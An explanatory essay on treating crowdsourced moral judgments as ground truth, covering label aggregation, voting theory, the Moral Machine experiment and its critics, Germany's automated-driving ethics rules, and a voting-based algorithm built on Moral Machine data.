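# Crowdsourced Moral Judgments as Ground Truth in Delphi and the Moral Machine

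## What it means to use people's moral judgments as correct answers

Machine ethics is the study of how computer systems could take moral considerations into account when they act or give answers. Some researchers start from principles they write themselves, such as a duty not to harm. Others ask large numbers of people to judge particular acts or dilemmas, then build a system that either reproduces their answers or votes on their behalf. The two best-known systems of the second kind are a voting procedure for driverless cars, which draws on answers from the Moral Machine website, and Delphi, a language model that judges everyday conduct.

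The Moral Machine shows visitors a driverless car that cannot avoid killing someone and asks them which of two outcomes they would choose. Its original purpose was to find out how people make such decisions. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) proposed using the answers to decide what a car should do. The team, from Carnegie Mellon University and the MIT Media Lab, built statistical models of the preferences of 1.3 million visitors from their choices, and designed a procedure that would in effect settle each new dilemma by a vote among them.

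Delphi is a language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict and produce text. A user types in an act, such as "helping a friend spread fake news", and Delphi returns a verdict, such as "it's bad". Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, who worked mostly at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, built Delphi and describe it in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*. They trained it on the Commonsense Norm Bank (Norm Bank for short), 1.7 million moral judgments that they compiled from existing datasets. The judgments came from crowdworkers, people paid small sums online to answer questions or label examples. The team had already run a public demo when *Nature Machine Intelligence* accepted the paper in December 2024.

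Both teams put pooled opinion in the place where an engineer who was building, say, a cat detector would put a fact.

### Where a model's correct answers come from

A supervised model learns from examples paired with answers. To build the cat detector, someone shows people thousands of photographs, asks whether each one contains a cat, and records what they say. The recorded answer for each photograph is its label. During training, software compares the model's output with the label and adjusts the model's internal numbers to make a match more likely next time. The builders then test the model on photographs that weren't used in training. The model's accuracy is the fraction of these photographs for which its output matches the label.

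The labels serve as the ground truth, meaning the answers that the builders treat as correct when they train or score the model. Labels become ground truth when the builders decide to use them this way, whether or not anyone has checked that they are right.

People disagree, even about photographs, so dataset builders often ask several people to label each example and combine their answers. They usually do this by majority voting, according to *How Accurate Does It Feel?* (2023), a study of how people perceive a classifier's mistakes, and *Perspectives in Play* (2025), which works on alternatives. The builders keep only the most common answer, called the majority label, and store it as a single value, 0 or 1 where there are two options.

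Suppose five crowdworkers label "reading your partner's text messages without asking" as either "wrong" or "acceptable". Four choose "wrong" and one chooses "acceptable". The dataset gains one row with the description and the label "wrong".

Majority voting discards the fifth person's dissenting answer and the size of the majority. When five people choose between two options, votes of 5–0, 4–1 and 3–2 for the same option all produce the same row in the dataset. The row also doesn't show why the dissenter disagreed. They may have had in mind a couple who share their phones, found the instructions unclear, taken "acceptable" to mean "legal", or clicked the wrong button. *How Accurate Does It Feel?* notes that collecting more answers doesn't necessarily make the majority more reliable.

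If five people judge a hundred acts and split four to one on each, a model that always returns the majority label scores 100 percent. It matches only 400 of the 500 individual judgments, or 80 percent. The five people also average 80 percent when scored against the majority label, because one of them is in the minority on each act. The model therefore scores higher than the people whose answers defined the test. Its accuracy score measures only how well it predicts what most members of one particular group said. The score is a poor guide to what any single member thinks, and it bears on right and wrong only if the majority's answer does.

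Some methods keep more of the information. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) contrast the single "hard" label with a "soft" label that records the distribution of answers, here 80 percent "wrong" and 20 percent "acceptable". They consider the soft label especially natural where the right answer is subjective. One can also train a separate model on each person's answers, which *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) describes as intuitive but sometimes too slow to be practical.

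A researcher can also keep the majority label and claim less for it. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026), which compares moral judgments by people and by language models, had three people judge each item and used the majority label as "a pragmatic comparison point, not as moral ground truth". It left items without a usable majority out of the score. This is reasonable, but the resulting agreement figure doesn't cover the cases that divided people most.

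The loose use of "ground truth" rarely matters for photographs. *Are You the A-hole?* (2026), which proposes replacing majority merging with explicit moral reasoning, treats "this is a cat" as beyond dispute and moral judgments as contested and dependent on context. "Beyond dispute" is a bit strong for a blurry photograph, but the majority label still stands in for something a person could check by other means, such as finding the animal, whereas there is no comparable check on whether an act is wrong.

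### What people think, and what is so

Here is one everyday act in two sentences:

- Most of the people in the survey think it is wrong to read a partner's messages without asking.
- It is wrong to read a partner's messages without asking.

The first sentence is a descriptive claim about what people think is right or wrong, and the second is a normative claim about what is right or wrong. Counting answers settles the first but not the second, at least not without further argument. A person can accept the first and reject the second without contradiction, as the lone dissenter among the five crowdworkers presumably does.

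Crowd labels blur the distinction between descriptive and normative claims. If four people in five call an action wrong, that is a descriptive fact about their answers, but the row in the dataset contains only the word "wrong". A model that learns from such rows will produce sentences with a normative form, such as Delphi's "it's bad". Delphi's verdicts carry no qualification, although Jiang and colleagues state explicitly that they designed it to predict descriptive judgments "rather than prescribing a 'moral truth'", and that they released the Norm Bank without necessarily endorsing the judgments in it.

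With the Moral Machine, researchers moved openly from descriptive claims to normative ones. The website records how people choose between victims, which supports descriptive claims. Noothigattu and colleagues write that their work began when they realised that the same data could also automate decisions. Anyone who wants a car to act on the result of a vote needs a reason why the vote should decide what the car does, and they might give two quite different reasons.

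### Guessing the weight of an ox, choosing a restaurant

One possible reason to treat people's judgments as correct answers is that the crowd probably knows. Galton (1907), in *Vox Populi*, reported on a competition at a livestock show in Plymouth, where visitors paid sixpence to guess what an ox would weigh after slaughter and dressing. From 787 legible cards, he gave the middle guess as 1,207 pounds and the true weight as 1,198. Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, went back to Galton's worksheets and found copying errors in both figures. The middle guess was 1,208 pounds and the ox weighed 1,197, which was also the mean of all the guesses.

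This is epistemic aggregation, which means combining judgments as evidence about an answer that is correct independently of the vote. The ox had a definite weight whatever people guessed, so a guess could be better or worse and individual errors could cancel out. Under certain conditions, a majority is also more likely to be right than any one of its members. One ox is little evidence for the judgment of crowds, and these guessers included butchers and farmers who wanted a prize. Galton nonetheless thought that the average competitor was about as fit to judge the ox as the average voter is to judge most political issues. He may have been right, but the guesses could be checked by weighing the ox, and most political issues have no comparable check.

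The other possible reason is that the outcome belongs to the people who vote. If four friends want noodles and the fifth wants pizza, the fifth has not made an error about where the group should eat. Voting is simply a fair way to end the discussion. This is preference aggregation: combining what people want into a collective choice, with no claim that the choice was correct beforehand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* sets out a classic defence of majority rule along these lines, which Kenneth May published in 1952. For a choice between two options, May proved that majority rule is the only rule that meets four requirements:

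1. It works for every possible combination of votes.
2. It treats all voters equally.
3. It treats both options equally.
4. It responds to changes of mind in the right direction. If some voters switch to an option, the result never moves away from that option, and a tie breaks in its favour.

Truth does not appear anywhere on the list.

Majority voting uses the same arithmetic whether people are estimating a fact or making a group choice. "Is it wrong to read your partner's messages?" is phrased like the question about the ox. It may be the same kind of question, if there are moral facts that people perceive with varying skill. It may also be closer to the choice of restaurant, with five people who hold different values and need a common rule. The person counting the five votes cannot tell which it is from the ballots or the wording of the question.

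The two readings call for treating dissenters differently. On the epistemic reading, the dissenter is probably mistaken, and it makes sense to give more weight to people with a good record. *The Majority Vote Paradigm Shift* (2025) takes this view of labelling in general and works out when a plain majority does as well as an ideal procedure that weights each worker's vote by their known reliability. Weighting votes this way would be absurd when friends choose dinner, because no friend is a more reliable source on what the group wants than the others, and unequal weights break May's second requirement. On the preference reading, the dissenter has lost a vote, may have a claim to get their way next time, and should be included in the vote in the first place if the decision affects them.

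Builders of moral AI sometimes use more than one reading. Noothigattu and colleagues start from the lack of agreed "ground-truth *ethical principles*" and propose to aggregate opinion instead, so that the car does what its voters regard as least catastrophic. This sounds like preference aggregation, but they also quote with approval an earlier suggestion that pooling many people's views can cancel out "idiosyncratic moral mistakes". That argument is epistemic, because people can only be mistaken if there is a correct answer.

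Chatbot training has the same ambiguity. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the main method AI companies use to tune language models, people compare pairs of answers and a program learns from their choices how to score answers. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out that the method treats conflicting choices as noisy evidence of one common truth, and that where people inherently disagree, it amounts to preference aggregation.

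### Plurality and Borda count

When there are only two options, the majority's choice is clear unless there is a tie. With three or more, there may be no majority for any option, so the group needs a voting rule, a procedure that turns people's rankings into one winner or a set of tied winners. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with 23 voters and three options. Suppose the voters are deciding what to do with a wallet lying in the street, and the options are to take it to the police (A), post it to the address inside (B) or leave it with the nearest shop (C).

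| Number of people | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

Plurality counts only first choices. A gets 4 + 4 = 8, B gets 9 and C gets 4 + 2 = 6, so B wins and the finder should post the wallet.

Borda count uses the whole ranking. With three options, a first place earns two points, a second place one and a third place none. A has 8 first places and 4 second places, so it scores 8 × 2 + 4 = 20. B scores 9 × 2 + 6 = 24, and C scores 6 × 2 + 13 = 25. C wins, and the wallet goes to the shop, although C has the fewest first places. A third common rule, instant runoff, drops the option with the fewest first choices and passes those votes to each voter's next choice. It eliminates C, and A then beats B by 12 to 11.

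So the same 23 people, with the same opinions, favour the post, the shop or the police depending on how their opinions are counted. If there were a correct answer, choosing a rule would be a technical question about which method errs least, like the choice between Galton's median and the mean, which turned out closer. If there is no correct answer, the rule determines what sort of support matters. Plurality favours options that many people rank first, while Borda favours options that nearly everyone finds tolerable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* reports little agreement among specialists about which method to use, and results in voting theory suggest that no method is best in every situation.

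Merging labels amounts to applying a voting rule, even when nobody involved thinks of it as an election. Halpern and colleagues show that if a program learns its scores from individual people's comparisons, then under idealised conditions it ranks the options as Borda count would. Many developers first reduce each comparison to its majority label, which changes the rule to Copeland's, where options are ranked by how many head-to-head majority contests they win. In the wallet example, A beats B by 12 to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8. Each option wins one contest and loses one, so all three tie when the program learns from majority labels, whereas C comes first when it learns from the individual answers.

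## The Moral Machine experiment and what its participants were asked

Visitors to the Moral Machine all answer the same question, "What should the self-driving car do?", by choosing one of two options. Edmond Awad and Sohan Dsouza of the MIT Media Lab built the website, which launched in June 2016 and soon went viral. In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) analysed the 39.61 million decisions that visitors from 233 countries and territories had made by December 2017.

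### Thirteen crashes per session

In every dilemma, the brakes of a driverless car have suddenly failed. One drawing shows what happens if the car stays on course, and the other shows what happens if it swerves. A different group of characters dies in each, and the visitor clicks on the outcome they prefer. Each group has one to five members from a cast of 20, which includes a baby in a stroller, a pregnant woman, doctors, athletes, executives, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat. Visitors who can't identify the characters can click a button for a written description.

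Each session has 13 dilemmas. One is completely random. The other twelve focus on six features, with two dilemmas for each: species, number of characters, age, gender, physical fitness and social status. In every dilemma, the software also randomly sets three more features: which group dies if the car does nothing, whether one group is riding in the car or both are on foot, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. With nine features there are about 26 million possible dilemmas, so almost nobody sees the same one twice.

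At the end of a session, the website shows visitors which character they spared most, which they sacrificed most, and how their priorities compare with everyone else's. They can share this summary with friends, which presumably helps explain the size of the sample. They can also fill in a survey about their age, gender, education, income, politics and religion.

### What one click reveals

Awad and colleagues illustrate the website with this dilemma. If the car stays on course, it kills three elderly pedestrians, two men and a woman, who are crossing against the signal. If it swerves, it kills its three passengers, a man, a woman and a boy.

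Each group has two male members and one female, so number and gender give no reason to prefer either. The two outcomes still differ in four ways. A visitor who keeps the car on course may want to save the younger group, let the harm fall on the people who broke the law, protect the passengers, or stop the car from swerving into anyone. A visitor who makes it swerve may think that people who choose to ride in such a car should bear the risk when it fails. The click doesn't show the visitor's reason, or whether they had one.

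Random variation over millions of responses avoids the problem. Suppose 1,000 visitors each judge a dilemma with older people on one side and younger people on the other. Because the software randomises everything else, the two groups are in the car about equally often, and in its path about equally often, so the effects of position roughly cancel out. If 745 visitors spare the younger group and 255 spare the older one, the difference between the two shares is 0.49.

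Awad and colleagues computed an average marginal component effect for each of the nine features, including age. An effect of 0 means that a feature made no difference on average, and an effect of 1 would mean that everyone chose according to it every time.

### What visitors preferred

From the strongest effect to the weakest, visitors leaned towards sparing:

1. humans over pets
2. more characters over fewer
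3. the young over the elderly
4. people crossing legally over people crossing illegally
5. people of higher social status over people of lower status
6. the fit over the large
7. females over males
8. pedestrians over passengers
9. whoever would survive if the car stayed on course

In the dilemma with the elderly pedestrians, most visitors would probably have let the car hit the three of them, because the preferences for sparing the young, sparing the lawful and staying on course all favor that choice. Only the weak preference for sparing pedestrians favors swerving.

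The team also compared individual characters with an ordinary adult. The probability of sparing a girl was 0.15 higher than the probability of sparing a man or woman. Participants were most likely to spare the baby, the girl, the boy and the pregnant woman. The criminal ranked below the dog and just above the cat.

These preferences varied little between groups of people. Among the 492,921 visitors in this analysis, none of the six survey characteristics changed any of the nine effects by as much as 0.1, and no subgroup had the opposite preference from the rest. For instance, both men and women preferred to spare females, but women did so more strongly.

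Countries differed more. The team took the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents and described each one by its nine effects, rescaled so that they could be compared. A clustering program then started with each country on its own and repeatedly merged the most similar groups. Three large clusters emerged:

- The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe.
- The Eastern cluster contains Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, among others.
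- The Southern cluster contains Latin America, France and some places with historical ties to France.

The preferences for sparing the young and people of high status were much weaker in the Eastern cluster and much stronger in the Southern one. The Southern cluster also strongly preferred sparing women and fit people, and had a much weaker preference for humans over pets. The preference for sparing people who were crossing legally was about equally strong in all three clusters, as was the preference for sparing pedestrians over passengers. The clusters mostly differed in how strong their preferences were, rather than in which option they preferred.

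Some of the variation followed known differences between countries. Respondents in more individualistic cultures cared more about the number of lives saved. Those in countries with greater economic inequality distinguished more sharply between people of high and low status, and those in poorer countries with weaker institutions were more tolerant of people who crossed the road illegally. The more a country differed from the United States on the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and values, the more its Moral Machine answers tended to differ from American answers (a correlation of 0.49). Awad and colleagues take these patterns as a sign that their data reflect something real. That seems fair, since careless clicking would be unlikely to correlate with the World Values Survey, but it doesn't make the sample representative.

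### Who took part

About 2.3 million people took part, making roughly 17 decisions each. Of the 586,000 who gave demographic information, 27 percent were women. Most users had been to college and were in their twenties or thirties. One country supplied 448,125 respondents, nearly a fifth of the total, while the smallest national sample in the cluster analysis had 101.

To see how much this mattered, the team compared its American respondents with a large government survey, the American Community Survey, and found too many men and young people. They then gave more weight to underrepresented groups. The direction and order of the effects stayed the same, except for the small one concerning pedestrians and passengers. Reweighting corrects only for what the survey measures, here gender, age, income and education, so it can't correct for whatever makes a person want to take part. Awad and colleagues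 say that the sample is probably close to the tech-savvy, internet-connected people who are likely to adopt driverless cars first, and that policymakers shouldn't take it as the final word on what society prefers.

### What the results were for

Awad and colleagues wanted carmakers and governments to know the public's preferences, but said these preferences "should not necessarily be the primary arbiter of ethical policy". They argued mainly that even if ethicists agreed on the right rules, people who disliked those rules could refuse to buy the cars or to tolerate them on the road. On this argument, the answers serve as a forecast of public reaction and only need to show what people think, so the majority doesn't have to be right and policymakers don't have to follow it.

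The paper sometimes goes beyond this modest use. It suggests that the three strongest preferences (for humans, more lives and the young) may be "essential building blocks for machine ethics". It ends by calling machine ethics an opportunity to decide as a community what is right or wrong, and to make machines "unerringly follow these moral preferences".

Germany already had rules to compare with the results. In 2016 its transport minister appointed a commission of 14 people under Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court. Its members included lawyers, philosophers, a Catholic bishop and executives from Daimler and Volkswagen. The Ethics Commission's *Automated and Connected Driving* (2017) contains 20 rules. Luetge, who sat on the commission, writes in *The German Ethics Code for Automated and Connected Driving* (2017) that few if any countries had produced such a broad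 code before regulating. According to the law firm Bird & Bird's note *German Government to adopt ethical rules for automated driving*, the government adopted an action plan in August 2017 to implement the rules.

Rule 7 requires cars to accept damage to animals or property if this prevents injury to people, which matches the strongest preference on the Moral Machine. Rule 9 strictly prohibits "any distinction based on personal features (age, gender, physical or mental constitution)" when an accident is unavoidable. This conflicts with participants' preference for sparing the young and their weaker preferences for sparing women and fit people. Awad and colleagues say that a government that refuses to give children special status will have to explain why, and must expect a strong backlash the first time a car sacrifices children. They don't say that Germany should change its rule.

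Rule 9 is harder to compare with the preference for saving more lives. It forbids weighing victims against one another but allows that general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable". The Ethics Commission explains that such programming happens before anyone knows who the victims will be. If it lowers every road user's risk equally, it is in everyone's interest in advance, including that of the people it later harms. The commission compares this to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people whom nobody can identify beforehand.

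However, the commission refuses to infer that a car may sacrifice one person to save several others, and it couldn't agree on what should happen when several lives are already in immediate danger. Awad and colleagues point to strong public agreement with saving the many, but their visitors chose which of two particular groups should die. That is closer to the choices the commission wouldn't endorse or couldn't settle than to the one it allowed.

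### The missing third answer

Moral Machine participants had no way to say that the car should ignore age. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested whether this omission had produced the apparent preference for treating people unequally. They recruited roughly representative samples totalling about 3,000 people in the United States and Britain, and analysed the answers of the 2,352 who passed their attention checks. They asked how designers should program cars to choose, covering one feature at a time. Some participants had to choose which group to save, for example killing elderly people to save children or the reverse. The others could also choose to treat the lives of both groups equally.

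When people had to pick a side, their answers closely matched the Moral Machine's global results. This is a useful replication because the samples were much more representative than the website's visitors and the method was simpler. When people could also choose equal treatment, they overwhelmingly did, and it was the most common answer for every feature except the number of lives. For example, 87.7 percent of those who had to choose between men and women saved the women, but 97.9 percent of those who could ask for equal treatment did so.

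Bigman and Gray also asked readers to imagine a Moral Machine that made people choose between black and white pedestrians. The pooled answers might well show a racial bias, but that wouldn't mean people want racist cars.

The Moral Machine team made three points in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020), published in the same journal. First, every dilemma varied at least two features, so visitors who thought age irrelevant could have decided on other grounds. If millions had done so, the effect of age would have vanished.

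The effect is an average, though, and an average can hide a split. Suppose 51 visitors in 100 ignored age completely and the other 49 always saved the young. The first group would spare the young half the time, for an effect of 0, and the second group would have an effect of 1. The overall effect would be 0.49, the figure the team found, even though a majority wanted the car to ignore age. The real visitors probably didn't divide so neatly, but the size of the effect alone can't rule out such a split.

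The second point is that the first two options in Bigman and Gray's survey contain the word "kill" and the third doesn't. The team notes that "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people" would describe the same policy as the third option, but fewer people would choose it. Bigman and Gray had partly anticipated this with a second survey of 843 Americans, in which the third option was to decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Support for ignoring gender was still 92.6 percent, and support for ignoring social status was 84.7 percent. The team replies that on half the questions the equality answer fell by 16 to 27 percentage points between the two surveys. The wording clearly matters, but not enough to account for majorities that large. The result changed for only one personal feature, crossing legally, with 53.1 percent now preferring to spare people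 who obeyed the law.

The third point rests on unpublished data from the website. After their 13 decisions, visitors could move a slider for each feature, for example towards the baby or towards the elderly person, with the middle meaning equal treatment. The team reported the settings of 585,531 people. Equal treatment was the most common answer for fitness, gender, pedestrians versus passengers, and swerving versus staying on course, but not for species, number of lives, age or crossing legally. Social status stood out because visitors had favoured high-status characters in their decisions but mostly chose equal treatment on the slider. The team accepts that people would probably be unhappy to see the bias towards high status put into practice.

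The sliders are weaker evidence than they look because each one started at the software's estimate of the visitor's preference, based on the forced choices they had just made, rather than in the middle. Nearly everyone moved at least one slider, but only 190,862 people, about a third, moved the slider for one feature. The team found the same pattern among the people who did move each slider, which helps, but those people had still started from the software's estimate.

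The two sides agree on more than their exchange suggests. By either method, people want cars to save more lives and to ignore gender, fitness and status. The main disagreement is about age. About 80 percent chose equal treatment in Bigman and Gray's first survey, while the slider responses clearly favoured the young. Age is also where the Moral Machine results conflict most sharply with the German rules. The evidence that the public wants cars to put children first is therefore much weaker than 40 million decisions would suggest.

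### Crashes without uncertainty

Real cars don't detect whether the person they are about to kill is a doctor. Harris (2020), in *The Immoral Machine*, accuses Awad and colleagues of "breathtakingly reckless assumptions", partly about the decisions that present-day vehicles can make. Jaques (2019), in *Why the moral machine is a monster*, argues that appearance doesn't reveal a person's worth, since some cancer researchers dress like homeless people and some serial killers wear expensive suits. She also reports engineers' complaint that such dilemmas are extremely rare and distract from more likely situations. The German commission said in 2017 that no technology could yet reliably predict and compare the harm from different manoeuvres.

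Awad and colleagues concede that their dilemmas make a technologically unrealistic assumption, complete certainty about who everyone is and who will die, but say it was necessary to keep the study manageable. They don't concede the objection about rarity. They argue that nobody can easily estimate how often such cases occur, because drivers who die can't report them and survivors may not have noticed them. They also argue that society needs an agreed rule however rare the cases are.

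They also argue that cars will have to divide up risk even when no one has to die, and this seems to be their best answer. A car that moves a little to the left to give a cyclist more room slightly increases the risk to someone else, and it may do so many times a day. But the website had no questions about this. Someone who would save a child over a pensioner when one of them must die may not want cars to pass a little closer to pensioners all day.

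### Whether the answers should shape policy

Jaques would object even if the survey were perfect and the public really did want cars to put children first. She argues that stated preferences are descriptive information and that majority support alone isn't a reliable guide to what anyone should do, which is one reason constitutions protect minorities.

Her main complaint is that the website asks visitors what one car should do once, whereas "an algorithm isn't a person, it's a policy", and a policy applies to everyone all the time. Saving the baby rather than the pensioner may seem right in a single crash. As a rule for all cars, she says, it would let children dart about a supermarket car park safely while the cars swerved into the elderly, who would lose their access to public space. Sacrificing people who cross illegally would amount to a death penalty for jaywalking. She would rather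 ask what kind of world each rule creates, and whether better crossings, guardrails and sightlines could prevent the dilemma. In the remaining cases, she thinks the fairest rule may be to leave the outcome to chance.

The car park example is an exaggeration, because the Moral Machine covers only crashes that the car can't avoid, and a car in a car park can usually stop. If such crashes are as rare as the engineers say, a rule about them would hardly change where old people can safely walk, so the objection from rarity weakens this part of her argument. It doesn't affect her other reason, that people are moral equals and a rule that ranks them is wrong however seldom a car applies it. The commission's test also applies to the whole rule. A program passes only if it lowers every road user's risk equally, so one that favours children over pensioners fails.

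Harris thinks the study is wrong about the nature of morality and law as well as about cars. Rigley (2022), in *When AI Ethics Goes Astray*, summarises a critique by Hubert Etienne and describes what the website recorded as "fickle, contradictory, and error-prone moral compasses". Some visitors favoured executives in their clicks but equality on the sliders, which gives that description some support.

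The team replies that it never asked governments to follow participants' answers, only to be aware of them. This is a good defence of most of the 2018 paper. Jaques could accept that a minister who plans to ban age-based rules should know how voters may react, and still think the ban is right. But the defence doesn't cover the paper's closing hope for machines that unerringly follow our preferences. Nor does it cover the voting system that Noothigattu and colleagues built on the same website's data, in which the answers decide what the car does.

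## An algorithm that votes on behalf of Moral Machine participants

A car whose brakes have just failed has a fraction of a second to act, which is too short to consult 1.3 million people. Noothigattu and colleagues get round this by predicting how each person would vote and doing most of the work in advance. Their method has four steps:

1. Ask people to compare pairs of outcomes.
2. Use each person's answers to learn a preference vector, a list of numbers saying how much weight their choices give to each feature of an outcome.
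3. Average everyone's vectors into one.
4. When a car faces a dilemma, score the possible outcomes with the averaged vector and choose the one with the highest score.

Two members of the team later worked on other systems of this kind. Kahng, Lee and colleagues (2020) call the individual models "virtual voters" in *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy*.

### From clicks to a preference vector

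Noothigattu and colleagues describe each outcome by 23 features of the group that dies. Twenty count the characters of each type, such as men, girls, doctors or dogs. The other three record whether the group is in the car or on foot, whether it is crossing legally, and how many characters it contains. An outcome's score is the sum of these features, each multiplied by the voter's weight for it. The score is written β·x, where β (beta) is the preference vector and x is the list of features.

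Suppose a voter has only three nonzero weights: −0.6 for each man killed, −0.1 for each dog and −1.2 for each girl. Outcome X kills a man and his dog, so it scores −0.7. Outcome Z kills a girl and scores −1.2. X scores 0.5 higher, so it is the less bad outcome.

People don't always make the same choice twice, so the model includes an element of chance. An outcome's utility, meaning how good it seems to the voter at that moment, is a random draw from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean β·x and variance 1/2. The voter picks the outcome with the higher draw. The difference between two independent draws has variance 1/2 + 1/2 = 1, which gives a simple formula:

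P(X preferred to Z) = Φ(β·(X − Z))

Here Φ(t) is the probability that a draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 falls below t. Φ(0) is 0.5, so a voter who scores two outcomes equally is equally likely to choose either. Φ(0.5) is about 0.69, so the voter in the example chooses X about 69 percent of the time. L. L. Thurstone published the original version of this model in 1927 to explain how people compare things in general.

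The software learns each visitor's vector from the choices that visitor made. For any candidate vector, the formula gives the probability of each of those choices, and the software searches for the vector that makes the whole set most probable, a method called maximum likelihood. Because the scores are simple weighted sums, the search was fast enough for the team to run it for 1,303,778 visitors. These visitors had made 18,254,285 comparisons in total, about 14 each, or roughly one session on the website.

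Weighted sums also limit which views a vector can represent. Some visitors may think that adults who cross illegally bear some responsibility for what happens but that children don't. The model can't represent this view because it gives illegal crossing the same weight whoever does it.

### Averaging five voters

In an emergency, a car couldn't run 1.3 million models, so the team replaced them with one summary model. Its vector is the mean of the voters' vectors:

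β̂ = (β₁ + β₂ + … + β_N) / N

Ideally, the summary model's predicted votes would match the average of the voters' predicted votes. Noothigattu and colleagues found no straightforward way to calculate the vector that does this best, so they matched utilities instead. They prove that the mean of the voters' vectors gives every outcome a utility as close as possible to the voters' average utility. But a model that matches the average utility may not match the average vote, as a small example shows.

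Four voters have the weights described above. A fifth is much more concerned about the man.

| | Man | Dog | Girl | Score of X (kills man and dog) | Score of Z (kills girl) | β·(X − Z) | Probability of choosing X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of four voters | −0.6 | −0.1 | −1.2 | −0.7 | −1.2 | +0.5 | 69% |
| Fifth voter | −3.0 | −0.5 | −1.0 | −3.5 | −1.0 | −2.5 | 0.6% |
| Averaged vector | −1.08 | −0.18 | −1.16 | −1.26 | −1.16 | −0.1 | 46% |

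Under the averaged vector, Z has the higher score, so the car kills the girl, even though four of the five voters would usually spare her. If you average the five probabilities instead of the five vectors, X gets (4 × 69.1 + 0.6) / 5, or about 55 percent of the vote, and the car spares her.

The two methods differ because voting limits each person's influence to one vote, while averaging lets a large enough vector outweigh any number of small ones. If the fifth voter's figure were −5 instead of −2.5, the vote share for X would barely change, but the average of the five figures would fall from −0.1 to −0.6.

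Some people may think that this is how it should work, because the car should consider how much each voter cares as well as which outcome they prefer. If four friends slightly prefer one restaurant and the fifth is allergic to most of the menu, the group should probably go elsewhere. This reasoning would justify averaging only if large weights meant that a person cared a lot.

### What a large weight shows

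The ratios between a voter's weights show how their choices trade one thing off against another. The four voters count one girl's death as much as the deaths of twelve dogs, because 1.2 is twelve times 0.1.

The overall size of the vector reflects how consistently a person chooses. The model gives everybody's utilities the same amount of random variation, so it can represent a very consistent person only with large weights. The fifth voter's −2.5 means that they would choose Z more than 99 percent of the time. This could be because they care intensely about the man, or because they apply a simple rule without much thought. A person who agonises over every dilemma and leans a different way each time gets small weights, however much they care.

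With about 14 comparisons per person, even consistency is hard to measure. There are 23 weights to estimate (in effect 22, as the total number of characters is the sum of the twenty counts). When there are fewer choices than weights, the software can usually find a vector of weights that fits every choice. Doubling that vector doubles every gap in scores, which makes each of the visitor's choices more probable under the model. This can be repeated without limit, so there is no best vector. Noothigattu and colleagues describe plain maximum likelihood with no penalty for large weights, so the length of some vectors may depend mostly on when the software stopped searching. A visitor whose 14 choices happened to be consistent could count for far more in the average than one who contradicted themselves once or twice.

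Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, avoid this problem by giving every voter's vector the same length when they analyze the averaging step. They point out that the length of the averaged vector doesn't matter, because the car chooses whichever outcome scores highest. But the lengths of the individual vectors affect the direction of the average.

### Why the voting rule stops mattering

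The summary model also makes probabilistic choices, which the team treats as the votes of an electorate. If the summary model ranks Z above X with 54 percent probability, 54 percent of the imaginary ballots rank Z above X. With three or more outcomes, every possible ranking likewise gets a share of the ballots, and the team can apply a voting rule to them.

This seems to raise the same problem as the lost wallet example, where three voting rules chose three different winners from the same 23 ballots. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that the problem can't arise with the summary model's ballots. Their proof uses a relation they call swap-dominance. Option a swap-dominates option b if every ranking that places a above b has at least as many ballots as the same ranking with a and b exchanged.

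They give an example with these ballots:

- 35 percent rank a, b, c
- 35 percent rank b, a, c
- 10 percent rank a, c, b
- 10 percent rank b, c, a
- 10 percent rank c, a, b

Swapping a and b turns the first ranking into the second, and each has 35 percent. The third and fourth are also a pair, with 10 percent each. The fifth has 10 percent, and its partner, c, b, a, has none. In every pair, the ranking with a above b is at least as common as the other, so a swap-dominates b. In the wallet example, neither the police nor the post swap-dominates the other. Four people ranked police, post, shop and nobody ranked post, police, shop, but nine people ranked post, shop, police and only four ranked police, shop, post.

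The theorem covers every voting rule that meets three conditions, which resemble the last three on May's list. The rule must be anonymous (it treats voters equally), neutral (it treats options equally) and monotonic, which here means that if a winner moves up on some ballots, it still wins and no loser becomes a winner. Plurality, Borda count and Copeland's rule all qualify. When the ballots come from the summary model, the highest-scoring outcome wins or ties for first place under every such rule.

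Suppose *a* has a higher score than *b*. Their utilities vary randomly by the same amount, so *a* is more likely than *b* to draw the higher utility. Every ranking with *a* above *b* is therefore at least as probable as the same ranking with the two exchanged, which means that *a* swap-dominates *b*.

Suppose that a rule chose b and rejected a. For each ranking with a above b, swap a and b on just enough of its ballots to reverse the balance between that ranking and its partner. The swaps only move b up and a down, so a monotonic rule must still choose b and reject a. But the ballots are now the original set with a and b exchanged, so a neutral rule must choose a and reject b. These outcomes contradict each other, so a monotonic and neutral rule that chooses b must also choose a.

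As a result, the car can score the outcomes and pick the highest without counting ballots. Removing an outcome it would have rejected also never changes its choice. Borda count doesn't generally have this property. If one voter ranks five options x, u, v, y, w and another ranks them y, w, x, u, v, then x beats y by 6 points to 5. If u and v become impossible, y beats x by 3 to 2. A car using Borda count could therefore choose a different victim because a route it wouldn't have taken had closed, which would be strange.

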